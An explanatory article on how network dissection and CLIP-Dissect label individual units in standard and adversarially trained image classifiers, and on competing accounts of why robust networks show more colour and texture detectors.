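# What single units detect in adversarially trained vision networks

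## Units, adversarial training and how network dissection works

Network dissection labels individual units of an image-recognition network with human concepts such as "dog", "striped" or "red". Researchers published the method in 2017 and have since used it, along with newer labelling methods, to compare standard and robust networks. A standard network learns from ordinary photographs, while a robust network with the same architecture learns from photographs that an algorithm has altered very slightly to cause misclassification. This procedure, called adversarial training, is meant to make the network resist such alterations. The units of the two kinds of network receive different labels, and researchers disagree about what the difference means. Most of the direct measurements date from 2017 to 2023.

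### Units and activation maps

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer contains filters, which are small grids of learned weights that slide across the output of the layer below. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, adds up the products and applies a non-linear function, typically one that sets negative sums to zero. The result is a grid of numbers called the activation map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. A unit is one output channel of a layer, sometimes also called a neuron or filter.

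Maps become coarser in deeper layers. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies a VGG-16 scene classifier whose last convolutional layer has 512 units. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, each unit produces a 14 × 14 map, which gives 196 numbers from which to work out what the unit detects. Each number corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels, although the network computes it from a larger surrounding region, the unit's receptive field.

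### Polysemanticity and superposition

A unit that responds to one concept is easy to label, but many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts with no obvious connection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives a strict definition of polysemanticity that requires two distinct concepts to each produce a large activation in the unit, and interventions on those activations to change the network's behaviour with respect to both. The looser sense requires only that the unit respond strongly to unrelated concepts. Labelling methods can test only the looser sense, because they record activations without intervening on them.

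Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer of *d* units represents more than *d* features, where a feature is a direction in the space of the layer's activations. At most *d* directions can all be at right angles to one another in *d* dimensions, so the features interfere, meaning that the presence of one slightly shifts the readings of others.

A layer with two units shows that polysemanticity can occur with or without superposition. Suppose the layer represents three features, spaced 120 degrees apart in the plane. There are more features than units, so at least one unit has to carry two of them, and superposition has caused polysemanticity. Now suppose the layer represents only two features, at right angles to each other but each at 45 degrees to the axes of the units. The features do not interfere and there is no superposition, yet each unit takes part in both. Real networks may do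 something similar. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even where the features do not outnumber the neurons. So even if robust training reduced polysemanticity, it would not necessarily have reduced superposition.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that keep the loss *L*, a measure of how wrong the network's prediction is, low on average over images *x* with labels *y*. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst permitted alteration of each image in place of the image itself:

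$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximization searches a set *S* of allowed perturbations δ for the one that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the network so that even this loss stays low. *S* usually contains every perturbation whose size, in a stated norm, is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Under the L-infinity norm no single pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the L2 norm the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, so a perturbation can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The inner problem has no exact solution that anyone can compute quickly for a deep network, and Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent. For the L-infinity case, the algorithm computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small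 step α in the direction that raises the loss, and, if the image has left the permitted set, projects it back onto that set:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))\right)$$

After several such steps, the network takes an ordinary training step on the altered image.

The paper gives some evidence for this approximation. For individual test images, restarting the search from 100,000 random points in the permitted set produced final losses that clustered tightly, with no outliers. This does not rule out an isolated, much worse perturbation, but it suggests that gradient methods are unlikely to find one. The paper's best network for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, reached 46% accuracy against the strongest attack it tested.

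Robust networks usually have lower clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified images) than standard networks of the same architecture, and a larger ε generally widens the gap. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify only unmodified images. This complicates any comparison of units, because a standard and a robust network of the same architecture differ in how well they do the original task as well as in how they learned it, and either difference could affect the units' labels.

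### Network dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treat every unit as if it were a segmentation program, which marks the pixels belonging to some concept, and score how well it does this for each concept on a long list from Broden. They assembled this image set from five existing annotated collections and added colour names automatically.

| Category | Classes | What the label covers | Average images per class |
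|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | whole image | 38 |
| Object | 584 | pixels | 491 |
| Part | 234 | pixels | 854 |
| Material | 32 | pixels | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | whole image | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | pixels | 59,250 |

One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a pixel on the front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". The rows of the table add up to 1,376 classes, but *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same method, gives a total of 1,197. Some words belong to more than one category, which may explain the difference.

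The procedure first runs every Broden image through the network and collects the unit's activation maps. It then sets a threshold $T_k$ for unit *k* so that the unit's activation exceeds it at 0.5% of all positions across all images. In a layer with 14 × 14 maps, this is about one position per image on average, though some images have many such positions and most have none. Because each unit has its own threshold, a unit with large activations overall gains no advantage.

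The activation map is coarser than the annotations, so the next step enlarges it to their resolution by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid points smoothly. Every pixel at or above $T_k$ goes into the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$. The method compares this mask with $L_c(x)$, the region that the annotation gives for concept *c*, using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together:

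$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over the whole data set, so a unit gets one score per concept rather than one per image. They exclude images that have no label of the same category as *c*, since a street photograph without texture labels, for instance, may still contain textures. Because of this exclusion, a unit's mask may cover more or less than 0.5% of the pixels in a given sum.

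A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. If a unit passes this threshold for several concepts, it keeps only the label with the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that have at least one unit. A layer with ten dog units and one cat unit has eleven concept detectors but two unique detectors. Randomly rotating a layer's axes sharply lowers the number of unique detectors, so the number depends on the axes as well as on what the layer encodes.

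The 0.04 cutoff is a convention. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors in each network but not the ranking of the networks. They did not include robust networks in that ranking, so a comparison of robust and standard networks can still depend on how detectors are counted. Scores also depend on which concepts Broden labels. A unit that responds cleanly to something absent from Broden scores badly, and the method cannot distinguish it from a unit that responds to nothing coherent.

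Zhou and colleagues describe a test of whether people agree with network dissection's labels. They used AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, which they had trained to recognise scenes. Raters saw the image patches that activated a unit most and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the fifth layer they accepted 71% of the network dissection labels, against 91% of descriptions that other people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. Of the units that people could interpret, 55 of 57 in the first layer responded to colours or textures, compared with 35 of 194 in the fifth, where 114 responded to objects. So the labels were least reliable in the layers where colour and texture dominate, which is a problem for any claim that rests on counting colour and texture detectors.

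### The 2020 version

Bau and colleagues revised the method in 2020. They changed each unit's threshold to the level it exceeds on 1% of positions, used a segmentation model instead of human annotators to label the images, and expanded the list to 1,825 concepts. They kept the cutoff at 4%.

The new list has 335 objects, 1,452 object parts, 25 materials and 11 colours. It has no textures or scenes, so a study that uses it unchanged cannot find texture detectors. The reference labels are also less exact than human ones, since the segmentation model reaches a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts when measured against human annotations.

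A low IoU can mean that a unit marks too little of an object, or includes area outside it, while still responding to the right images. Bau and colleagues found that unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 matched "airplane" with an IoU of only 9.0%. They then used the unit's peak activation as an airplane classifier on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 object classes that the network had never seen. It separated the two airplane classes from the rest with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

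### A worked example

In a made-up example, the images with object labels contain 10 million pixels, and a unit's mask covers 50,000 of them, or 0.5%. Dogs cover 120,000 pixels, 20,000 of which are also in the mask. The union is 50,000 + 120,000 − 20,000 = 150,000 pixels, so the IoU is 20,000 / 150,000 = 0.133, which is well above the cutoff for "dog".

Real dog units have similar scores. On the project page for *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues show selected units from three scene-classifying networks, and the six dog units score from 0.108 to 0.216. The highest score shown for any concept is 0.293, for a train unit.

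A mask of 50,000 pixels scattered at random would share about 600 pixels with the dogs, for an IoU of roughly 0.0035. To reach the IoU cutoff of 0.04, the unit's mask must share about 6,540 pixels with them, eleven times as many. That is still only 13% of the mask, so a unit can qualify as a dog detector even when 87% of the area it marks contains no dog.

Suppose the same unit also shares 8,000 pixels with cats, which cover 100,000 pixels. Its IoU for "cat" is then 8,000 / 142,000 = 0.056. The unit passes the threshold for both animals but is labeled only "dog", so its overlap with cats isn't counted. It's debatable whether this unit is polysemantic, since it may simply respond to fur, but the one-label rule would also hide one of the two concepts in a unit that detects dogs and car wheels.

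### Why large concepts score low

The size of the mask limits the score, as a short calculation shows. If a concept covers more area than the unit's mask, the best possible outcome is for the mask to lie entirely inside the concept's region. The intersection is then the whole mask and the union is the whole region, so

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\max} = \frac{\text{area of the mask}}{\text{area of the concept}}$$

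A perfect unit, one that never fires outside its concept, can do no better than this.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest IoU, mask of 0.5% (2017) | Highest IoU, mask of 1% (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 9.1% | 0.055 | 0.11 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

This limit affects colours most. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9.1% of the area, and a perfect detector for it would only just pass in the 2017 version. A colour that covers an eighth or more of all pixels cannot have a detector. The limit is less predictable for other categories, because the sums use only some of the images. A unit that responds to stripes will probably mark more than 0.5% of the pixels in the texture photographs, which raises its maximum possible score. But a texture label covers the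 whole photograph, so the unit has to fire over most of that area to score well.

The ceiling for colours is the same in a standard and a robust network because each unit marks 0.5% of the area in both. The ceiling therefore cannot give one network more colour detectors than the other. It can cause colour detectors to be missed in both, and it makes a direct comparison between the numbers of colour and object detectors in one network hard to interpret.

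The ceiling also bears on a common criticism. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that the best matches between units and concepts reach only about 30%, and that even in ResNet, the architecture with the best results, only a small fraction of units pass 4% for any concept. The first complaint seems too harsh to me in one respect—

a mask of fixed size holds even a perfect detector to 0.25 when its concept covers 2% of the area. The second complaint stands, and so does a further objection in the same work, that a match in location does not show that the network uses the unit to recognise the concept.

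### CLIP-Dissect

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removes the need for annotated regions. It takes the network under study, a set of unlabeled images, and a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions to produce similar vectors for an image and a text that fits it.

CLIP first scores every image against every word. The method then runs the same images through the network under study and averages the unit's activation map over all positions, which leaves one number per image. Finally it looks for the word whose scores best fit the images that activate the unit most. Plain cosine similarity did badly at this last step, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The authors settled on a score they call SoftWPMI, a soft form of weighted pointwise mutual information:

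$$\mathrm{sim}(t,k) = \sum_x \log\left[1 + p(x \in B_k)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\right] - \lambda \log p(t)$$

Here $B_k$ is the set of images that exemplify unit *k*, and $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to word *t* for image *x*. Membership of $B_k$ is graded, with $p(x \in B_k)$ falling from 0.998 for the image with the highest activation to 0.97 for the hundredth, and zero for all others. An image that fits the word perfectly adds nothing to the sum, while a complete mismatch subtracts about 6.2 for the top image and about 3.5 for the hundredth, so mismatches further down the ranking lower the score less. The last term, with λ set to 1, penalises words that would suit the top images of the layer's other units equally well.

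A unit counts as interpretable if its best score exceeds 0.16. Oikarinen and Weng chose this cutoff using ratings from two evaluators, who judged whether a unit's label matched the ten images that activated it most. They took the lowest cutoff at which the labels above it averaged 0.75, counting "yes" as 1 and "maybe" as 0.5. By this standard, 77.8% of the units in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet are interpretable. This figure can't be compared directly with a count of units above an IoU of 0.04, because the two scores measure different things.

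Each unit in a classifier's final layer stands for one class, so its correct label is known. On the final layer of a scene classifier, with both methods using the Broden vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the testable units correctly, against 44% for network dissection. However, these units stand for whole scenes, so the test does not depend much on where in the image a unit responds.

Where in an image a unit fires matters inside the network, but the averaging step discards it. If one unit fires on dogs and another on the grass beneath them, and both fire in the same photographs to the same extent, CLIP-Dissect has to give them the same label. Oikarinen and Weng found errors of this kind in early layers. A unit that probably detects stripes was labelled "zebra", one that probably detects blue was labelled "underwater", and the method failed to identify another unit's response to white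 backgrounds. The wrong labels tend to name objects and scenes, so CLIP-Dissect may undercount the colour and texture detectors that a comparison with robust networks is meant to find.

Both methods also use only a unit's strongest responses. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled more widely, they found that the labels fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things. Colour labels fitted this wider range better than object labels did, partly because the image set contains few examples of any one object.

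In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) put the two methods into one framework, with a cutoff that depends on the method, and used it to follow networks during training. In a standard scene classifier, the units in the last block of layers matched textures and other simple patterns after the first pass through the data, and object and scene detectors appeared later. Because robust networks usually have lower clean accuracy, a surplus of texture detectors in them could come from robustness itself or from having learned the task less well.

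There are two views of what measurements like these show about robust units. One is that adversarial training replaces object detectors with detectors of colour and texture, which makes the units less informative to people. The other is that it gives the units cleaner features, because a robust network cannot rely on faint patterns that a small perturbation would erase.

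## The view that robust training trades object detectors for colour and texture detectors

On this view, adversarial training leaves a network with fewer units that respond to dogs, cats or people and more that respond to red, stripes or open sky, so the units' labels are less useful for understanding how the network separates one class from another. The largest set of measurements supporting this view is in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020). In 2023, Khan and colleagues found a change in the same direction with a different labelling method, a smaller network and smaller images.

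### The ImageNet networks

Chen and colleagues compared standard and robust versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. All six networks learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, but the robust ones trained only on adversarially altered photographs. The training algorithm altered each photograph using seven steps of projected gradient descent, limiting the change to an L2 norm of 3.

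A 224 × 224 colour image holds 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1, a perturbation that spreads this budget evenly changes each value by about 0.008, or two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, which nobody would see. The same budget could instead turn three black pixels white and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers examined | 5 | 12 | 5 |
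| Units examined | 1,152 | 5,808 | 3,904 |
| Clean accuracy, standard | 56.52% | 69.78% | 76.13% |
| Clean accuracy, robust | 39.83% | 43.57% | 57.90% |
| Accuracy under attack, standard | 0.18% | 0.08% | 0.35% |
| Accuracy under attack, robust | 22.27% | 31.23% | 36.11% |

The robust networks lose between 17 and 26 percentage points of clean accuracy, which affects how to interpret all the results below. A smaller weakness is that Chen and colleagues trained the robust networks themselves but downloaded the standard ones already trained, so the two networks in a pair may also differ in training details unrelated to attacks.

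### Which labels become more common

Chen and colleagues then used Broden to run network dissection on every unit in the table, and labelled each unit with the concept that had the highest IoU. The robust networks had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object and part detectors in all three architectures.

| Robust compared with standard | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
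| Colour detectors | +117% | +102% | more (standard: 127) |
| Texture detectors | +7% | +34% | more |
| Object detectors | −28% | −20% | fewer |
| Part detectors | fewer | −26% | fewer |
| Share of units that shift to colour or texture | about 11% | about 15% | about 10% |

The last row comes to roughly 130 units in AlexNet, 870 in GoogLeNet and 390 in ResNet-50. The two networks in each pair were trained separately and have no units in common, so "shift" refers loosely to the difference in how many units have each kind of label.

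A percentage can make a small group look important. Colour detectors more than double in AlexNet, but double from what? The standard ResNet-50 has 127 of them, about 3% of the units examined. For AlexNet the percentages themselves allow a rough estimate. Suppose the standard network has *C* colour detectors and *T* texture detectors, and the 11% is the net gain in the two together. Then

$$1.17\,C + 0.07\,T \approx 0.11 \times 1152 \approx 127$$

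*T* cannot be negative, and *C* and *T* together cannot exceed 1,152, so *C* must lie between about 40 and 110. Adversarial training would then add roughly 50 to 130 colour detectors to a network of 1,152 units. That is a real change in the network's make-up, though most units keep the same broad kind of label. Chen and colleagues have released their trained networks and dissection code, so anyone can compute the exact counts.

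The mix of detectors within the object category also changes. Compared with the standard AlexNet, the robust one has 30 fewer dog detectors, 13 fewer cat detectors and 11 fewer person detectors, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceiling. ImageNet classification requires distinguishing about 150 kinds of four-legged animal, so dog and cat units are useful in a standard network. Sky and ceiling are large, smooth regions with little internal structure. The robust AlexNet also has many more texture detectors for simple patterns such as "striped" and "banded".

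Some of the new sky detectors may actually detect colour. MIT CSAIL's *13/96 units covering 7 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a page of dissection results for the first layer of a standard AlexNet, lists a unit labelled "sky" with an IoU of 0.06. A first-layer unit responds to a patch only a few pixels across, so it can detect sky only as a patch of a certain colour and smoothness. If many of the robust network's 40 extra sky units work this way, the 28% fall in object detectors understates how far the network has moved towards simple features.

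The increases in colour and texture detectors are often larger in the higher layers. In AlexNet, the fall in object detectors and the rise in colour detectors are both clearest in the fourth and fifth of its five convolutional layers. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because units in higher layers are more specific to the task. The location also makes the finding more credible, because raters in Zhou and colleagues' study accepted far more of the labels in AlexNet's fifth layer than in its first.

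Chen and colleagues state no minimum IoU for a label, whereas the original method required 0.04. In the first-layer results from MIT CSAIL, only 13 of 96 units pass that cutoff, and the best matches just below it are "banded", "white", "lacelike" and "bubbly", all textures or colours. Without a cutoff, units like these would count as texture and colour detectors. A robust unit that had merely lost a good match with "dog" could then be counted as a texture detector because of a poor match with "bubbly". The examples that Chen and colleagues illustrate have IoUs of 0.041, 0.054 and 0.057, all slightly above the original cutoff. Recounting the units at several cutoffs would show how much of the shift comes from weak matches.

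### The same change on small images

Khan and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR10, which has ten classes of 32 × 32 pixel images. They trained the robust network against attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which could change every pixel value by up to about 3% of the full range. They trained the standard network the same way but without the attacks, so this pair is better controlled than the ImageNet ones. After 40 passes through the data, the standard network reached 94.29% accuracy on clean images, while the robust one reached 83.42% on clean images and 50.00% under attack.

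They labelled the units with CLIP-Dissect, using Broden's images and its list of concepts. In the last block of layers before the classifier, 30 units of the robust network had colour labels, against 2 in the standard network. The robust network had fewer units for objects, scenes and parts. Some of the missing units had matched the very classes that the network learns to recognise:

| Label | Standard network | Robust network |
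|---|---|---|
| Dog | 15 | 1 |
| Car | 11 | 3 |
| Cat | 10 | 3 |

Khan and colleagues report that these patterns held across several trained models, although the counts come from one pair.

The agreement with the ImageNet results is stronger evidence than a repetition with the same labelling method would be, because the two methods have different weaknesses. Network dissection has a ceiling on colour scores that CLIP-Dissect lacks, and CLIP-Dissect's typical mistakes should make it undercount colour detectors rather than overcount them. The rise in colour detectors that both studies report is therefore unlikely to come from a flaw in only one method.

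The study also followed the two networks during training. Their unit labels looked similar until epoch 5 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), then began to diverge. By epoch 10, the standard network had many units for the target classes, while the robust network still relied on colours. The word "replaces" in summaries of this view is therefore slightly misleading, because in this experiment the robust network never developed many dog detectors for colour detectors to replace.

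### Smoother filters

Neither set of counts explains why the labels change. Chen and colleagues looked for a mechanism in the weights, starting with the 64 filters in AlexNet's first layer. They paired each filter from the standard network with the most similar one from the robust network. The robust filters were visibly smoother, and their edge detectors were often black and white where the matching standard filters mixed several colours.

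They measured smoothness with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values in a grid. A filter whose weights jump back and forth from one position to the next has a higher total variation than one whose weights change gradually.

| Mean total variation of the filters | Standard | Robust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 110.20 | 63.59 | −42% |
| GoogLeNet | 36.53 | 22.79 | −38% |
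| ResNet-50 | 18.35 | 19.96 | +9% |

They then fed both AlexNets photographs, first clean and then with random noise added to every pixel, and measured the total variation of the activation maps. The noise made the first-layer maps rougher in the standard network but hardly changed them in the robust one. This suggests an explanation for the labels too. If the first layer filters out pixel-scale detail, later units can't form detectors for fur or whiskers, so they detect colours and broad patterns instead.

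ResNet-50 does not fit this account well. Its robust version shows the same shift in labels towards colour and texture, even though its filters are slightly rougher on average than the standard version's, so smoothness throughout the network cannot be necessary for the shift. The first layer could still do the blocking, because its filters are smoother in the robust version.

The accuracy figures fit this account less well. On photographs with Gaussian noise, the robust AlexNet classifies 56.1% correctly against 11.1% for the standard one, as the account predicts. Robust training also makes GoogLeNet's filters much smoother, but its accuracy on the noisy photographs falls from 56.3% to 26.8%. Chen and colleagues tested each pair only on photographs that both networks classify correctly without noise, so lower clean accuracy does not explain the fall. The robust ResNet-50 scores 45.0% against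 38.4% for the standard one, though another version of the paper reverses the order. Smooth filters may well block noise in AlexNet's first layer, but they do not reliably make a network better at classifying noisy images, and nobody has shown that they cause the change in labels.

### Whether perturbations remove the detail that objects need

Khan and colleagues suggest that objects, scenes and parts more often rely on high-frequency patterns, meaning fine detail that changes over a few pixels. Small perturbations easily disturb these patterns, so in their account adversarial training pushes the network towards more robust features such as colour. This explanation does not depend on the smoothness of filters. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human Like Behavior Under Adversarial Training*, also give a possible explanation based on frequency, but for why robust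 classifiers rely more on shape.

A single linear filter shows how this could work. Its response is the sum of the pixel values *x* multiplied by the weights *w*. Under an L-infinity budget ε, the worst perturbation moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and changes the response by

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_i w_i \delta_i = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

In a made-up example, two filters each have absolute weights that add up to 1, so an attack with ε = 8/255 can shift either response by up to 0.031. The first filter averages the red values in a patch. If the patch goes from grey to red and its average red value rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the response rises by 0.4, about thirteen times the largest shift the attack can cause. The second filter responds to fine fur, with positive weights on the pale hairs and negative weights on the dark gaps. If hairs and gaps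 differ from the average brightness by only 0.02, the response is 0.02, and an attack can erase or reverse it. A network trained against such attacks therefore gains little from the fur filter.

The fur filter fails in this calculation because the fur is faint, regardless of how fine it is. Narrow zebra stripes in strong black and white would easily survive the same attack. Fine detail in photographs is often faint too, which is probably why the two properties get confused. If attacks remove faint patterns, bold textures can remain, which is consistent with the robust AlexNet gaining labels such as "striped" and "banded". If attacks removed patterns for being fine, texture detectors should become rarer along with object detectors, but they become more common in the ImageNet networks, by 34% in GoogLeNet.

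An L2 budget adds a preference for large regions. The worst perturbation now changes the response by ε times the square root of the summed squared weights. For a filter that averages *N* values, this comes to

$$\epsilon \sqrt{N \cdot \frac{1}{N^2}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With the budget of 3, an attack can shift the average of one colour channel by 0.3 over a 10 × 10 patch, which is a very large change, but by only 0.03 over a 100 × 100 patch. It can therefore change the average colour of a dog's eyes and muzzle, the small features that identify it, much more than that of a sky or ceiling, which fills a large patch. The robust AlexNet's swap of dog detectors for sky detectors fits this calculation, although the calculation is only a guide to units deep in a network, which are far from linear.

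The proposed cause fits the pattern of labels fairly well if we consider faintness and size instead of fineness, but neither study demonstrates it. Neither measures how much fine or faint detail a dog detector uses, or how much an attack disturbs dog units compared with colour units. Neither study varies the perturbation budget and recounts the labels. That would test the proposed cause directly, because a larger budget should remove more object detectors if the cause is correct.

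There is also evidence that a similar change can happen without an attack. Chen and colleagues found more colour and texture detectors in a ResNet-50 trained on photographs with artificially altered textures. Khan and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further to find signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The number of object and scene detectors fell, and texture detectors came to make up most of the interpretable units. Retina photographs contain no everyday objects such as dogs, so detecting dots and patches is more useful for this task. It seems that units come to detect whatever is useful for the training images, and that adversarial perturbations are one of several things that can make object detectors less useful.

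### Lower accuracy as a rival explanation

A robust network also classifies ordinary photographs less accurately, and this alone might reduce the number of dog and cat detectors. Khan and colleagues instead think that adversarial training harms the network's ability to detect higher-level concepts, and that losing those concepts may be an important reason why accuracy on ordinary photographs falls. Chen and colleagues suggest that if each robust unit computes something simpler, a robust network needs more units to do the same job, which would fit the finding by Mądry and colleagues that robustness requires extra capacity. But the detector counts would look the same if a third factor limited both accuracy and object detectors, or if learning the task poorly caused the loss of object detectors.

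The early training of standard networks makes the alternative plausible. According to the network dissection project page at MIT CSAIL, some units start as detectors for low-level patterns or simple concepts such as "road" and later become detectors for complex ones such as "car". The robust AlexNet, with its extra sky and ceiling detectors and missing dog detectors, resembles a network that stopped partway through this process. So does the robust ResNet-18, whose units kept detecting colours while those of the standard ResNet-18 moved on to other concepts.

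However, units may not always detect textures before they detect objects. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* reports that when a standard AlexNet learned to classify scenes, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. Units in the last convolutional layer did not first become texture or material detectors. If this is typical, unfinished learning alone does not explain a surplus of texture detectors in the higher layers of a robust network.

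Khan and colleagues had most of what they needed to separate the two explanations. They saved the standard network at successive points in training, during which its clean accuracy must have passed 83.42%, the robust network's final accuracy. Counting the standard network's dog, car and cat units at that point would show whether the two networks have the same unit labels when their accuracy is equal. Khan and colleagues report that many class units were present by epoch 10, but they do not compare the two networks at equal accuracy.

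In the ImageNet study, Chen and colleagues also examined two ResNet-50s that could provide a stronger test. Both were trained by AdvProp, a method that mixes ordinary and adversarial images. They reach 77.31% and 77.01% on clean photographs, slightly better than the standard network, and 69.02% and 73.55% under attack. If they had the usual number of dog detectors, low accuracy would be the likelier cause of the difference in the purely adversarial networks, whereas a surplus of colour detectors despite their accuracy would suggest that robustness itself was the cause. But the published comparison of labels leaves them out. Their scores under attack also need checking with stronger attacks, because they are about twice the 36.11% of the ResNet-50 trained only on adversarial images.

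The unit counts don't show that robust networks lose the ability to detect objects. The robust ResNet-18 still classifies 83% of CIFAR10 images correctly, though only one unit in its last block of layers has the label "dog". The information that separates dogs from cats must be in that block, spread over units with other labels. Bau and colleagues showed how this can happen when they rotated a layer's axes, which removed many detectors but no information. Adversarial training may have done something similar, making objects harder to find by reading the labels one unit at a time while leaving the classifier able to combine the units.

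### More general features

Both studies describe a benefit of the change. Khan and colleagues describe the robust network's features as more general and less tied to the task, and suggest that the standard network's features may in effect be overfitted to its training classes. A unit that responds only to dogs helps with little besides dog photographs, but one that responds to brown or to stripes could help with almost any visual task. Both studies connect this with 2020 work by Salman and colleagues on transfer learning, in which a network trained for one task supplies the features for another. According to Khan and colleagues, that work found that robust networks had the better features for transfer.

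On this view, the trade still happens, but a lower count of object detectors would be a sign of flexibility. That might be welcome to someone who wants to reuse the network, though not to someone who wants to interpret its units. The idea is also consistent with the shift being largest in the higher layers, where a standard network's units are most closely adapted to its own classes.

The evidence for the link is thin. Neither study trained its robust networks on a second task, so neither shows whether the networks with the most colour detectors transfer best. Khan and colleagues cite the greater diversity of concept types in the robust network, but this diversity is a measure of how evenly the units spread over broad categories such as colour and object. Thirty colour units can cover at most the eleven colour names in Broden, so the network could become more balanced across categories without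 detecting a wider range of things. Robust features might also transfer well for reasons largely unrelated to their labels, such as their resistance to faint patterns that happen to predict the class in one set of photographs but not in the next. One could test the link by comparing how well robust networks adapt to a new task when they differ in their number of colour and texture detectors but have the same budget and clean accuracy.

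## The view that robust training gives units cleaner features

A label such as "dog" names the concept that best matches a unit's strongest responses to ordinary photographs. The same unit may also respond to patterns too faint for people to see, and network dissection would not reveal these responses. On this view, adversarial training removes many of them. A robust unit may detect something simpler than a dog, but the images that activate it are a more reliable guide to what it detects.

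The idea starts from a comparison with human eyesight. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, note that adversarial training makes a network ignore a chosen set of changes to its input. People also ignore small perturbations, so a network that has learned to do the same should be more likely to use the features that people use. This is plausible, but a network could ignore everything that people ignore and still combine the rest in ways nobody understands. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review generally favourable to robust networks, also hedge on this point, describing what would follow "if this property were to be confirmed".

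The evidence for this view consists of pictures of what activates a unit, a mathematical account of how its weights change, and tests of its label on adversarial images.

### Pictures of what activates a unit

Feature visualization synthesizes an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. It starts from any image, computes how each pixel affects the unit's activation, shifts all the pixels slightly to raise that activation, and repeats. An adversarial attack works almost the same way, but it raises the classifier's loss and must keep the total change to the image within a small limit.

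Engstrom and colleagues applied this method to the layer just before the classifier in a ResNet-50. They call that layer's output the representation, *R(x)*. In this architecture, each of its 2,048 components is the average of one unit's activation map in the last convolutional layer, so raising a component means making one unit fire more strongly across the image. For a component *i* and a starting image $x_0$, they searched for the change δ that solves

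$$\max_{\delta}\; R(x_0 + \delta)_i$$

The search took 200 steps, with a nominal limit of 1,000 on the L2 norm of δ. The limit had no effect, because even an all-black and an all-white image of 224 × 224 pixels are only about 388 apart in this norm. Engstrom and colleagues also left out the usual techniques for making the picture look better, such as randomly shifting the image between steps. These techniques make it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network.

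They trained their main networks on Restricted ImageNet, which groups many ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". The robust network, trained with an L2 perturbation budget of 3, reached 92.39% accuracy on clean images and 81.91% under attack. The standard network reached 98.01% on clean images and 4.74% under attack.

In the robust network, the search produced patterns that the researchers could easily recognize. A given component led to the same concept whether the search began from noise or from a photograph. In the standard network, the search increased the component just as easily, but the image often still looked like the starting point or contained abstract patterns that were hard to recognize. Random shifts and rotations improved the pictures from a standard VGG-16, but the researchers still judged them far less clear than those from the robust network.

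They could also stop the search as soon as the chosen component exceeded all the others. When the search started from a photograph, this added a feature to the scene and left the rest recognizable. Their two examples are "stripes", which is a texture, and "red limbs", which combines a colour with a body part. A clear picture therefore does not imply that the unit detects a whole object.

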